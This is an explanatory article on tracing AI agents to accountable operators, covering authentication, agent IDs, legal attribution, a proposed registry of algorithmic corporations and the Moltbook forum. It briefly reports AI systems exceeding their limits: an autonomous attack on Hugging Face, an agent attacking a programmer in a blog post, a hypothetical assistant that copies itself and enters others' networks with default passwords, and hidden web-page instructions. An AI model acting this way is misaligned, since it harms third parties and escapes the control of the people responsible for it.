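# Tracing AI agents to an accountable operator: authentication, broken attribution and disclosure

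## What does it mean to trace an AI agent to its operator?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending messages, buying goods or writing code, with limited human direction. Unlike a chatbot, it deals with third parties as well as its user. It is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it or collect damages from it. Anyone it harms has to find the person or organisation behind it, and tracing means following the records from the action back to that party. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares this link to a car's licence plate, which leads through a registry to a driver.

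An AI agent's actions can involve several parties. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and is accountable for its actions. The user is the person the agent acts for, and is sometimes also the operator. The developer built the model or the agent software. A platform is a service where agents hold accounts or act, and it sets the rules for doing so. The counterparty is the person, business or other agent that the action is directed at.

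Suppose Asha asks an assistant hosted by company A to find her a hotel room in Lisbon for two nights, at no more than €150 a night. The assistant passes the price search to an agent run by company B, picks one of the results and books the room. Asha is the user, company B is the operator of the search agent, and the hotel is the counterparty.

### Two candidates for the operator

The assistant's operator is less obvious. Company A hosts it, keeps its logs and can switch it off, while Asha tells it what to do. Researchers have applied the label to both providers and customers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "deployer" for the entity that operates an AI system and serves it to users, which here is A. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) defines the operator as the customer who builds and deploys the agent and holds an account with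 the company hosting the model. Asha would fit that definition if she had written her own booking agent and rented only the language model from A.

The arrangement can have more layers. If A rents its model from a larger laboratory, the laboratory's logs identify only A's account, and tracing the agent to Asha requires A's records. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) notes that such chains of deployers exist but leaves them for later work.

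Both candidates may be partly responsible. Asha can fairly blame A if its software ignored the €150 limit, but not if she typed the wrong dates. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) summarises a workshop on agents whose participants thought that builders, integrators, platforms and users each shape an agent's behaviour and have to share responsibility for it. So a successful trace may produce a short list of parties without settling how to divide the blame among them.

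### Four questions about one booking

The hotel could ask whether whatever sent Asha's booking is a machine, which software it is, who is accountable for it, and what it is allowed to do. People often confuse these four questions, but answering one doesn't answer the others.

Suppose the hotel's website uses a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep software out, and the assistant fails it. The hotel learns only that it is dealing with a machine. A law that makes companies tell people when they are dealing with an AI system has the same gap. Chan and colleagues observe that under the European Union's AI Act, people may learn that they are dealing with an AI but not which one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in *Back to the Future* that consumer services may struggle even to tell an agent from a human, especially when the user has given the agent her own password.

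Suppose that the booking request carries the name of A's assistant. Anyone can copy a name into a request, so the hotel would want proof. But even good proof of the software's identity would be little help in deciding whether to allow the request, as the digital-identity specialist Heather Flanagan argues (Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*). The product's name also doesn't identify which copy of the assistant made the request. A may be running a million copies at once, and the hotel's complaint concerns only the one that was working for Asha.

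Knowing who answers for the assistant does not show what it is permitted to do either. The hotel might have A's name and Asha's name and still not know whether Asha agreed to a non-refundable rate. A hotel can also have sound evidence that somebody authorised a purchase of up to €300 without learning who that was. Flanagan makes this point too, and it matters for privacy because many transactions need proof of permission but not a name.

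### The technical terms, and what each one proves

Authentication means checking, usually with a secret or a cryptographic key, that an actor is who it claims to be. When Asha logs in to her account with A, A authenticates her. Authorization means deciding what an authenticated actor may do, for instance whether Asha's assistant may spend money or only search. Both normally happen before an action.

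Attribution means establishing, mostly after the fact, which agent took an action and which person or organisation answers for it. It depends on the records that other steps left behind. The word is used in two senses, which causes confusion. Chocron and colleagues use the narrower one, finding the account behind an agent's conduct. Good logs can identify that account. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a more demanding sense, in which attribution means working out which agents, and which principals (the parties for whom agents act), caused an outcome and bear responsibility for it. Deciding whether A's assistant or B's agent caused the wrong booking, for example, takes an investigation and perhaps a court.

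A digital signature is a way to check where a message came from. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software computes the signature from the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that a holder of the private key signed exactly this message. *How to Count AIs* (2026) relies on this for agents that move money. An outsider can verify that a wire transfer carried a valid signature, and the key's holder cannot easily deny it later. An agent can sign its requests to websites in the same way. But the signature identifies only the key. Tracing the key to an operator requires a record of whose it is, and a thief who copies the key can also produce valid signatures.

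An access token is a piece of data that a service issues and an agent presents with its requests, usually so that the user doesn't have to share a password. It represents a permission, such as reading Asha's calendar until Friday. Many are "bearer" tokens, which work for whoever holds them. NIST therefore warns that bearer tokens and API keys (fixed codes that give access to a service's software interface) do not prove identity. If the assistant presented a token naming both Asha and itself, the hotel's record would show delegation, meaning that an agent was acting for a user. If it logged in with Asha's password, the record would name only Asha, which is impersonation even if she shared the password willingly.

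### When the booking goes wrong

Suppose the assistant books a non-refundable room for the wrong weekend, at €210 a night. Asha wants her money back, and the hotel wants to keep it. Without a special tracing system, each party would have ordinary records of only part of what happened.

| Party | What its own records show | What it would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Asha | Her instruction, the assistant's confirmation, the charge on her card | What the assistant sent to the hotel, and that B had any part in it |
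| Company A | Asha's account and instruction, the assistant's messages to B and to the hotel | How B's agent arrived at its prices and dates |
| Company B | A search request from A and the results that B returned | Which booking followed from the search, and what the user had asked for |
| The hotel | A guest's name, a payment, the web traffic behind the booking | Whether software made the booking, who runs it, and what Asha had allowed |

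Nobody here is hiding, but the facts are held in four places and no common reference number links them. Chocron and colleagues find the same split in much more serious cases. The victim sees what an agent did but not the account behind it, while the company hosting the model sees the account but not what the agent did outside its systems. Their example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained an autonomous attack, and OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in the evaluation that had produced it. The attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source, so nobody could connect the events until the two companies' investigations came together.

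### Where the idea of an agent ID came from

Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, was the first author of three papers that developed proposals to give agents their own identifiers. The first, *Visibility into AI Agents* (February 2024), started from the premise that governments and the public had little information about who was using agents, where and for what. Chan and colleagues proposed real-time monitoring, activity logs and agent identifiers. An identifier would show whether an agent took part in an interaction and, if specific enough, which agent it was. It could be a line in the header of a request to a booking service, or a watermark on an image.

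They also wanted an "agent card" to go with the identifier. It could describe the underlying system (test results, past incidents), the particular copy (its goals, tools and permissions) and the people and companies involved, including the user. If victims reported a financial scam, a regulator could match the identifier on the transactions to a card and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

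*IDs for AI Systems*, published later in 2024, proposed attaching such an identifier to an instance, which is roughly one user's chat session with one system. Two people using the same assistant have separate instances, which can behave differently because of their instructions, a malfunction or an attacker's interference. The paper compares the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which belongs to a particular Boeing 747 and can be used to look up that plane's maintenance history.

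An ID in this sense contains an identifier, which is a unique string that refers to the instance, and attributes, which are any information that could relate to the instance. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggested three attributes for a basic version that deployers could build: a system card (the document describing the system and its tests), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

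That short list does not include the user's name. The authors thought that attaching a user identifier might be appropriate only where the stakes are high, as when a company's AI system interacts with critical infrastructure. In their example about scam phone calls, the police use the ID to find the deployer and then, perhaps with a warrant, examine the deployer's logs. The hotel in Lisbon would likewise get a pointer to A and to one session on A's computers, and would need A's cooperation to learn more.

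A counterparty can rely on an ID only if it arrives unaltered, its claimed author really wrote it, it belongs to the instance in question, and the counterparty trusts the author. Encrypted connections help protect the ID from alteration, digital signatures help verify authorship, and methods that bind an ID to a particular output can tie it to the instance. The paper doesn't address trust in the author. It also leaves out accuracy, which is a separate problem because an honest author can attach the wrong information. For example, the paper reports that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card.

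Chan and colleagues acknowledged other weaknesses. An attacker could pass off an agent as an innocent user's and get that user falsely accused, so the researchers advised against treating an ID as the sole or conclusive evidence in an investigation. People could lend their IDs, and those who run agents on their own machines have no deployer to issue one. A long-lived ID could also let outsiders track a user across services, much as cookies do. Some of the benefits were modest too. In the scam-call example, police could already ask internet providers to trace the callers' addresses, so IDs might only save them time. Chan and colleagues recommended limited experiments, in which a service might slow down agents without IDs but would still let them in.

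*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) separates functions that earlier papers had partly combined. Identity binding means authenticating a person or company and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. Certification supports claims about the agent, such as which tools it can access or how autonomous it is. An agent ID identifies the instance and can include the results of both. Chan and colleagues stress that identity binding does not require publishing anyone's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when needed, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

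The 2025 paper also explains why existing tools were not enough. An access token belongs to one service, so it cannot connect an agent's dealings with a hotel to its dealings with an airline, or a sub-agent to the agent that created it. Internet addresses change, and several people can share one. But IDs carry risks too. Thieves can steal them or use them to pick out valuable targets, and a loss of anonymity can deter whistleblowers. As an example of how certification can fail, the paper cites TRUSTe, a firm that certified websites' privacy policies, often without carrying out any checks. One study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without it.

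By 2026 the general idea had appeared in consensus statements such as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which includes a principle of "traceable identity". Under this principle, it should be possible to establish which agent did what, for whom and with what authorisation, using verifiable identifiers and time-limited credentials that the agent cannot pass on. Practice is less consistent. Under A2A, a protocol from Google that lets agents find and talk to one another, each agent publishes a file, also called an Agent Card, that gives its name and skills and can state who operates it. These cards are self-declared, as *AI Identity* (2026) points out, so a dishonest operator can publish whatever it likes. If B's card names B as the operator of the search agent, A still needs another way to check.

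## Why must someone be findable behind every agent?

Suppose a judge sides with the hotel in Lisbon and orders somebody to pay €420 for two nights on the wrong weekend. Addressing the order to the assistant would be pointless, because the assistant owns nothing. Deleting the session that made the booking would also achieve little, because company A may already have closed it and can start an identical one within seconds.

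A penalty deters only those with something to lose. AI agents can respond to some penalties. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who wrote *How to Count AIs*, built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the expected legal consequences change. But the penalty has to threaten something the agent needs for its task, such as money or computing power, and at present those belong to somebody else. A court that wants to punish the mistake or have it put right therefore has to reach A or Asha.

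### The arithmetic of getting caught

The economics of law has a simple formula for when a threat works:

expected sanction = probability of being identified × sanction

Someone who weighs costs against benefits will hold back if the expected sanction is larger than the gain. Suppose an operator could make 100 by having its agents post fake hotel reviews, and the sanction is 1,000. With a 20% chance of identification, the expected sanction is 200, which outweighs the gain. With a 5% chance, it is only 50, so the operator expects to profit from posting the reviews. The tipping point is 10%, the gain divided by the sanction.

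A bigger fine can make up for a low chance of identification only if the operator can pay it. At a 5% chance of identification, a fine of 3,000 brings the expected sanction to 150, which would be enough if the fine could be collected. But an operator who has only 400 can't pay more than that, so raising the fine above 400 adds no deterrence. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof, and only a better chance of identification would increase the sanction they expect.

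| Chance of identification | Fine | What the operator can pay | Expected loss | Does it outweigh a gain of 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | All of it | 200 | Yes |
| 5% | 1,000 | All of it | 50 | No |
| 5% | 3,000 | All of it | 150 | Yes |
| 5% | 3,000 | 400 | 20 | No |
| 20% | 3,000 | 400 | 80 | No |
| 50% | 3,000 | 400 | 200 | Yes |

An operator who would have only 50 left to lose after spending the proceeds would go ahead even if identification were certain. Prison can deter people who have no money, but it depends on identification even more than a fine does. A court can sometimes freeze an account without knowing who owns it, but it has to identify a person before it can imprison them.

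The formula leaves a lot out. People misjudge their chances, and some would not accept a 5% risk of ruin for any sum. Even after the operator is identified, the victim has to prove the case and collect the money. If only half of the identified operators ever pay, a 20% chance of identification means only a 10% chance of payment, and the expected sanction drops to 100, which equals the gain. *How to Count AIs* lists some reasons a known principal may never pay: they may be in another country, dead, insolvent or hard to locate.

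Even operators who mean no harm have a reason to hide. If an agent's mistake could cost its operator 1,000, cutting the chance of identification from 20% to 5% saves the operator 150 on average. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect this temptation to be general, since anyone who runs an agent risks liability for its errors and would prefer, other things equal, not to be traced. Hiding is also easy. They estimate that starting a new copy of an AI model is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a shell company.

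### Reasons that have nothing to do with punishment

If the assistant malfunctions and sends the same booking every few seconds, the hotel mostly wants it to stop. The hotel can block the requests, but that won't protect other hotels. Company A can switch the assistant off, but sometimes there is no such company. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone can download an open-weight model, whose internal parameters the developer has published, and run and modify it without the developer's oversight. If Asha runs such a model on her own computer, she may be the only person who can stop it.

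An agent's operator may not know that anything is wrong. An attacker could have hidden instructions in a web page that her agent read, or the agent could have misunderstood her. A message to her would often be enough to fix the problem, but somebody has to know where to send it. When an agent called MJ Rathbun attacked a volunteer programmer in a blog post, the programmer did not know whose agent it was.

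Compensating victims requires more reliable tracing than deterring operators does. In the example above, a 20% chance of identification was enough to deter a solvent operator. But some operators will still cause harm through recklessness or bad luck, and if investigators find only a fifth of them, four out of five victims will get nothing from the operator who harmed them. Each victim needs the operator in their own case to be found, unless that operator has paid a deposit in advance.

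Finally, some rules limit what one party may do, and agents make them easy to evade. Suppose the hotel lets each customer hold one room for a day without paying. An operator with forty agents could hold forty rooms, because each agent would look like a separate customer. To enforce its rule, the hotel needs to know that the agents belong to the same party, but it may not need that party's name.

### How the law assigns a machine's acts to people

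Courts have had little trouble connecting software's actions to its operator when everyone knows who the operator is. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, which the airline refused.

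In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including chatbots. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

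Even with the chatbot linked to Air Canada, Moffatt still had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the information was wrong or misleading, that the airline had been negligent in giving it, that relying on it was reasonable, and that doing so had cost money. Moffatt did not have to look for the operator, because the chatbot was on the airline's own site. The kind of software did not matter, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about it.

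The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) now offers a more general rule for contracts in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that countries can enact. Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they have not, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". That person can't escape attribution just because the result was unexpected. In its guide to the text, UNCITRAL describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own.

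It isn't always clear who counts as the user. The guide suggests looking for the person with the strongest link to the action, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited. In Asha's case these factors conflict, because A controls the software but she gets the room. But the guide also distinguishes a person who uses a system to make a contract from a company that only offers the system as a service. So the booking would probably count as Asha's. Any complaint she has about the software would be a separate matter between her and A, which the Model Law does not cover.

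An optional article protects her from the most extreme errors. If the assistant had offered €21,000 a night, the hotel could not hold her to it, because she could not reasonably have expected the offer and the hotel should have realised that. A booking for the wrong weekend at €210 looks ordinary to the hotel, so the article probably wouldn't help her.

All of this assumes that the hotel can find Asha and hold her to the contract. If the booking was made with an invented name and a stolen card, attributing it to "the person who uses the system" doesn't tell the hotel whom to serve with a claim. UNCITRAL did not set out to solve that problem. The guide separates attribution in this sense from authentication, and Article 9 leaves it to other laws to decide what people must disclose about the systems they use. Amazon, by contrast, could sue Perplexity over its shopping agent because it knew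 which company to sue.

The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, part of a joint project with UNCITRAL, offer a stopgap, since national laws based on the Model Law will probably take time. Businesses could put rules for automated systems into a framework contract or an online marketplace's terms. But this only helps parties who have already agreed to deal with one another, and someone whom a stranger's agent defames or defrauds usually has no such agreement with the stranger.

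### Which copy did it?

*How to Count AIs* opens with a story set in 2030. A user lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and sends small, cheap agents to examine the router and nearby access points. Three months later, two FBI agents knock on the user's door. At least one of these AIs had used default passwords to get onto other people's networks, including a defence contractor's. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" that approved one of the routes.

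It isn't obvious how many agents took part. The assistant and its copies could count as one agent, because they are the same software pursuing the same task, or as eighteen, because each has its own instructions and memory. Counting by model would split up agents from different companies that were working together. An agent can also change piece by piece, as its developer updates the model and its memory fills up, until nothing of the original remains. Outsiders can observe only what the agents do, and two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

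Arbel, Goldstein and Salib distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects each action to a human principal. "Thick" identity sorts the agents themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty can fall on the one that misbehaved. They explain the need for thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't improve Betty's behaviour. If each twin is happy so long as one of them gets her way, Anna will willingly confess to whatever either of them does.

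Those who want to hold both humans and AI agents accountable think that holding humans accountable will not be enough. An employer can hire and supervise carefully and still fail to foresee an employee's crime, which is why the law punishes the employee as well. Users of AI agents are in a similar position, because they hand over decisions so that they don't have to review each one.

Tracing, though, can succeed with much of the puzzle unsolved. If all eighteen copies were working for one user, the defence contractor can find that user without knowing whether the copies were one agent or eighteen. The count matters more to an engineer who has to find and stop the copy that is still running. It also matters when copies serve different people, as the copies of A's assistant do.

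### A company run by software

*How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public registry would hold its owners' identities and its public keys, and a change of owner would take effect only once the registry recorded it.

The owner would give a master private key to a managing agent, which could then issue tokens with narrower powers to other agents. One might be allowed to look at the router's settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. Each agent would present its token when it acted, and the counterparty would check the signature and the limits against the registry, much as a browser checks a website's certificate. After an incident, investigators would follow the token back to the master key, the key to the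 A-corp, and the A-corp to its owner. This would work even if the agent that held the token no longer existed, because anything an agent does under the A-corp's credentials counts as the A-corp's own act. In ordinary dealings, the counterparty would not learn the owner's name.

A-corps own property in order to provide thick identity. Agents need money and computing power to pursue any goal, so the managing agent has a reason to share its powers only with agents whose goals match its own. A-corps whose managing agents choose badly will lose their assets and drop out. On this theory, outsiders don't have to work out which agents share a goal, because the surviving agents will have sorted themselves into coherent units.

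The A-corp is still a proposal, so for now it can be tested only on hypothetical cases. It handles Asha's booking well. If her assistant's token had allowed no more than €150 a night, the €210 reservation would have failed the hotel's check. A booking for the wrong weekend would still have gone through unless the token also specified the dates, but the hotel would have had a reliable way to find a responsible party.

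Signatures help much less with the break-in that opens the article. The article suggests that investigators could examine signatures after discovering unauthorised access to a network. But an intruder can log in to a router with a default password without signing anything, and has no reason to leave a signature. Investigators might find signed records of other things the same agents did, such as buying computing power. If the operator ran an open-weight model on its own machine, there might be no such purchase.

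Arbel, Goldstein and Salib accept that voluntary registration would leave large gaps. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle had no chance to check its credentials. Some agents will present false ones. Some counterparties, such as money launderers, prefer not to know whom they are dealing with, and others would rather save the cost of checking. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib therefore want the law to require agents to register before taking economically significant actions, and to require businesses to verify those agents. Businesses that failed to check could share the liability. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare.

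Even a compulsory registry wouldn't guarantee that there was money to collect. The A-corp proposal includes limited liability, under which owners normally lose no more than they have put in, partly to encourage people to use A-corps. But an A-corp with assets of 50 can pay no more in damages than a person with 50. In the fake reviews example, even an A-corp that was certain to be identified would expect to lose only 50 and gain 100. As the paper points out, courts can already "pierce the veil" and pursue owners personally when a company has too little capital, when owners mix its money with their own, or when it is a cover for fraud. Owners who direct wrongdoing are liable anyway. The paper also accepts that limited liability could be dropped if it works badly. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes deterrence depend on a second lawsuit against the owner, and a minimum capital requirement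 would be simpler.

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki argued for banning companies run by algorithms because he thought they would mainly be useful for crime. Another concern is that these companies could register wherever the rules were weakest. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that governments can control access to their markets and to computing power. They also consider the danger that A-corps would help AI systems accumulate wealth and influence, and answer that the state could tax and restrict A-corps and seize their assets.

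A country that only wanted to trace agents could require existing companies and individuals to register the keys their agents use. That would provide most of the benefit of thin identity without letting software run a company, so the country would not have to settle whether software should be allowed to do so.

### What the Singapore Consensus asks for

The principle of traceable identity in the 2026 Singapore Consensus requires no new legal entity. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew up the document after a conference in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies, government institutes and universities. The principle is one of ten in a companion report on managing the risks of agents. In that report, identifiers and credentials let a counterparty check whom it is dealing with and help people intervene when an agent malfunctions or does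 harm. They also let investigators attribute an action afterwards, which is the only one of the three uses that has much to do with blame.

The companion report divides the work among four groups. Model developers should supply verifiable information about their models' origins and capabilities, and signal major changes, such as further training, so that others know to renew the agent's credentials. Agent developers should build the systems that issue credentials and let an agent prove who authorised it and for what. Deployers should manage those credentials from issue to expiry. Cloud platforms should tie each credential to one computing environment, so that a thief can't use it elsewhere.

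Some questions remain open even in theory. Suppose Asha asks the assistant to keep looking for a cheaper room for a month and then logs out. Bengio and colleagues want organisations to decide in advance whether the assistant's credentials expire when she logs out, pass to something else or need her renewed approval. Another difficulty is that systems now create, clone and delete agents so quickly that giving each one lasting credentials is impractical. These agents need credentials that expire almost as quickly, so a record of which operator they belonged to has to be kept somewhere else.

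The principle is a voluntary statement of good practice. Bengio and colleagues observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them. China may go further. According to the companion report, a 2026 guide from the Cyberspace Administration of China calls for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, deployment method, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. The platform would help a victim identify a product, though not necessarily its operator.

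### Is the person named the one to blame?

Nobody can examine an operator's conduct without knowing who the operator is, but identifying the operator does not show that it did anything wrong. Moffatt had to prove negligence against an airline whose identity was never in doubt, and the UNCITRAL guide treats attribution as a preliminary step before any rules on liability.

A more serious worry is that the named party could become a scapegoat. In the story of the home network, the easiest person to find is the user, who tapped "Yes" and declined to read the technical details. *How to Count AIs* argues that holding someone liable for harm they could not practicably have prevented deters nobody and may be unfair. Courts can guard against this by asking what the person could have known and done. But they need evidence, and in Asha's case most of it is in A's logs. A law that made users identifiable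 without requiring companies to keep their logs and produce them in a dispute would shift blame towards the people least able to defend themselves.

Developers may deserve part of the blame too. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and reinforce their doubts and negative emotions. No user had caused this, and it was up to OpenAI to fix it. If a similar fault appeared in agents belonging to a thousand operators, investigators who traced each complaint to a different operator could miss the common cause. With open-weight models, the fault may instead lie with someone who removed the safeguards after the developer released the model. To divide the blame fairly, an investigator would need to know which version of the model the agent used, who had modified the model, and who was running the agent.

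## How do platforms tie an agent's account to an operator?

An investigator trying to identify an agent's operator will usually start with an account. Most agents need one to post, edit or buy anything online, and whoever opened it had to give the platform some information about themselves. How much the investigator can learn from the account depends largely on what that information was and whether anyone checked it.

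### From registration to log entry

Suppose a travel site lets agents post hotel reviews, and Asha wants her assistant to post one of a hotel in Lisbon. The site could connect the assistant to her in four steps.

1. Asha opens an account and accepts terms that make her responsible for whatever her agent posts.
2. She proves something about herself. The site might email her a code and ask her to type it in, which shows that she can read mail sent to that address.
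3. The site generates a key, a long random string, and stores a record of it with her account. Asha gives the key to the assistant.
4. The assistant sends the key with every review. The site looks the key up and logs the time, the review and the account.

If a hotel complains about a review, the site's staff can use the same records to trace the review back to the key, the account and the email address. Any of these steps can fail. If Asha gave a throwaway address, the staff will find only a mailbox that nobody checks. If somebody copies her key, the log will attribute that person's reviews to her. If she uses one key for five agents, the log can't show which of them posted the review, and the site can't cut off one without cutting off the other four. And if the site deletes its logs after 30 days, the staff can't trace a review when the complaint arrives on day 31.

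Cryptography can make the link between agent and account much harder to tamper with. In *MAGIQ* (2026), a research design for systems of many agents, the user names the agent and states which device and internet address it runs on. The agent's name and her username together form a unique ID. She generates keys for the agent and signs them, along with its address and the public keys of the provider that will register it. The provider checks that nobody else is using the ID or the address, verifies the signatures, stores an entry that links the agent to the user, and signs the agent's details. Neither side can then substitute another key unnoticed, because the other side's signature would no longer match. But the signatures tie the agent to a username, and whether that username leads to a person depends on what the user had to prove when she opened the account.

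### What an operator might have to prove

Platforms can choose among several kinds of proof, which differ in how much they reveal about the operator and how hard they make it for one person to pose as two people.

| Proof | What it shows | What a second identity costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of an email or social media account | Somebody could read the mailbox, or post from the account, on the day of the check | Often only a few minutes | Throwaway accounts; accounts that the owner later deletes or renames |
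| A payment card | A card issuer accepted the charge, and usually has a customer's name on file | Another card, possibly a prepaid one | Stolen cards; prepaid cards bought with cash; a friend's card |
| An identity document | The document looks genuine and, if the platform also asks for a live photo, its holder resembles the picture | A stand-in, or a forged or stolen document | Forgeries; people who pass the check for a fee and hand over the account |
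| A registered company | An official register lists a company of that name, usually with an address and directors | A registration fee and some paperwork | Shell companies; directors who only lend their names; companies that have since dissolved |

The ranking is rough. A company's registration can be more useful than a passport to a victim seeking compensation, because it gives an address for legal papers and perhaps some assets to claim against, but a prosecutor who needs to identify a person may find only a hired director. A payment card is stronger evidence than the platform's own records suggest. The platform may hold little more than a name and part of the card number, but the bank that issued the card has normally checked its customer's identity, so a court can learn more than the platform could.

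The cost of a second identity can deter abuse even if nobody ever traces the operator. Suppose someone needs forty accounts to post fake hotel reviews and expects to make 100 from them, or 2.50 per account, before the site deletes them all. If each account costs 0.10 to set up, the operator spends 4 and keeps 96. If each requires a different identity document at 20 apiece, the operator spends 800 and loses 700. Any price above 2.50 per account makes the scheme unprofitable. But a fraudster who expects to make 5,000 from a single account will still pay 20 for it. Raising the price of an identity therefore deters schemes that need many accounts, but does little about a serious crime that needs only one, where someone has to be able to find the person responsible.

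If a platform accepts the same proof of identity more than once, the proof no longer makes each extra account harder to open. A passport check may reliably identify the owner of a thousand accounts, but it doesn't limit how many that person can open unless the platform counts the accounts tied to each passport.

### Moltbook: 1.5 million agents and 17,000 owners

Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit where AI agents post and people watch, opened in the last week of January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said AI had written all of its code. Within days the site reported 1.5 million registered agents.

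Moltbook tied an agent to a person through a post from the person's X (formerly Twitter) account, a kind of proof that is easy to supply. Tom's Guide's *1.6 million AI bots are on Moltbook* describes the procedure. When an agent registered, it received an API key and a claim link. It then gave its owner the text of a post that announced the claim and included a verification code. The owner published the post from a personal X account and pasted its address into Moltbook, which checked it and then showed the owner's X handle on the agent's profile. Until somebody completed these steps, the agent stayed in a "pending claim" state, according to *Moltbook Registration*, a guide for a service that lists agents on several registries at once.

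At the end of January, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that outsiders could read Moltbook's whole database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Wiz concluded that the site consisted largely of "humans operating fleets of bots".

The ratio doesn't fully support that conclusion. Registering an agent and claiming it were separate steps, so many of the 1.5 million may have had no owner. Most had also never posted. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) counted 20,894 agents that had published at least one post by 2 February, about 1.4% of those registered, and 17,745 of them had a linked X handle. There were therefore about as many active, claimed agents as owners. Some people certainly ran many agents, but the ratio of 88 agents per owner is better evidence of how easy it was to register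 an agent than of how many a typical owner ran.

The site had three separate weaknesses, and each damaged a different part of the link between a post and a person.

**Nothing limited how many agents one person could create.** Wiz found that a simple automated loop could register millions because the site had no rate limit (a cap on how often one party can repeat an action). Ning Li of Tsinghua University looked for signs of mass registration in the names of 22,020 early agents and found that 31% belonged to groups of three or more with the same base name, including 167 called some version of "coalition_node" (*The Moltbook Illusion*, 2026). Some of these groups are probably coincidences, such as the 125 agents with variations on "Gpt", but it's unlikely that 167 strangers independently chose "coalition_node".

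Li also found four accounts that wrote 32.4% of all the comments in the early data, almost all of them on a single day, 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li infers that one person controlled all four. However, their wording was more varied than that of ordinary accounts, which is evidence against a single operator, and Li allows that there may have been several operators or one who deliberately varied the instructions. Claiming could not show whether the four accounts had the same operator, because it connects an agent to an X handle and one person can have several handles.

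Ordinary rate limits don't solve this problem, because a cap on each account restrains a person only if the platform knows which accounts are theirs. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which collected Moltbook data from January to March, ran into a limit of about 100 requests a minute. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) found spam campaigns that peaked at around 5,000 posts in one minute. Fifty accounts could post that many without any of them exceeding 100 requests a minute.

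**Nothing on Moltbook showed that an agent was a machine.** A person could post as an "agent" by sending an ordinary web request. Moltbook later required agents to solve a CAPTCHA before posting, but 10a Labs noted that people could solve it by hand, or have a language model solve it and post through a script.

Li tried to separate the two from outside, using the timing of posts. Most agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, free software that wakes an agent at set intervals, typically every four hours or more, to check the site. An agent left to itself should therefore post fairly regularly, while one whose owner keeps prompting it should not. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

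coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An agent that posts every four hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25. Li classified agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were classified as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest scored in between.

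These figures are suggestive at best. Li had no agents whose true status was known, and 82% of accounts had posted too little to classify. The main check used a shutdown of about 44 hours in early February, after which every agent needed new credentials. Li reports that irregular posters dominated the first six hours after the restart and interprets this as a sign of human intervention. But Li also attributes a surge of regular posters over the next three days to their not needing manual reconfiguration, which is hard to reconcile with the credential reset. A person could also make an agent look autonomous by prompting it on a regular schedule.

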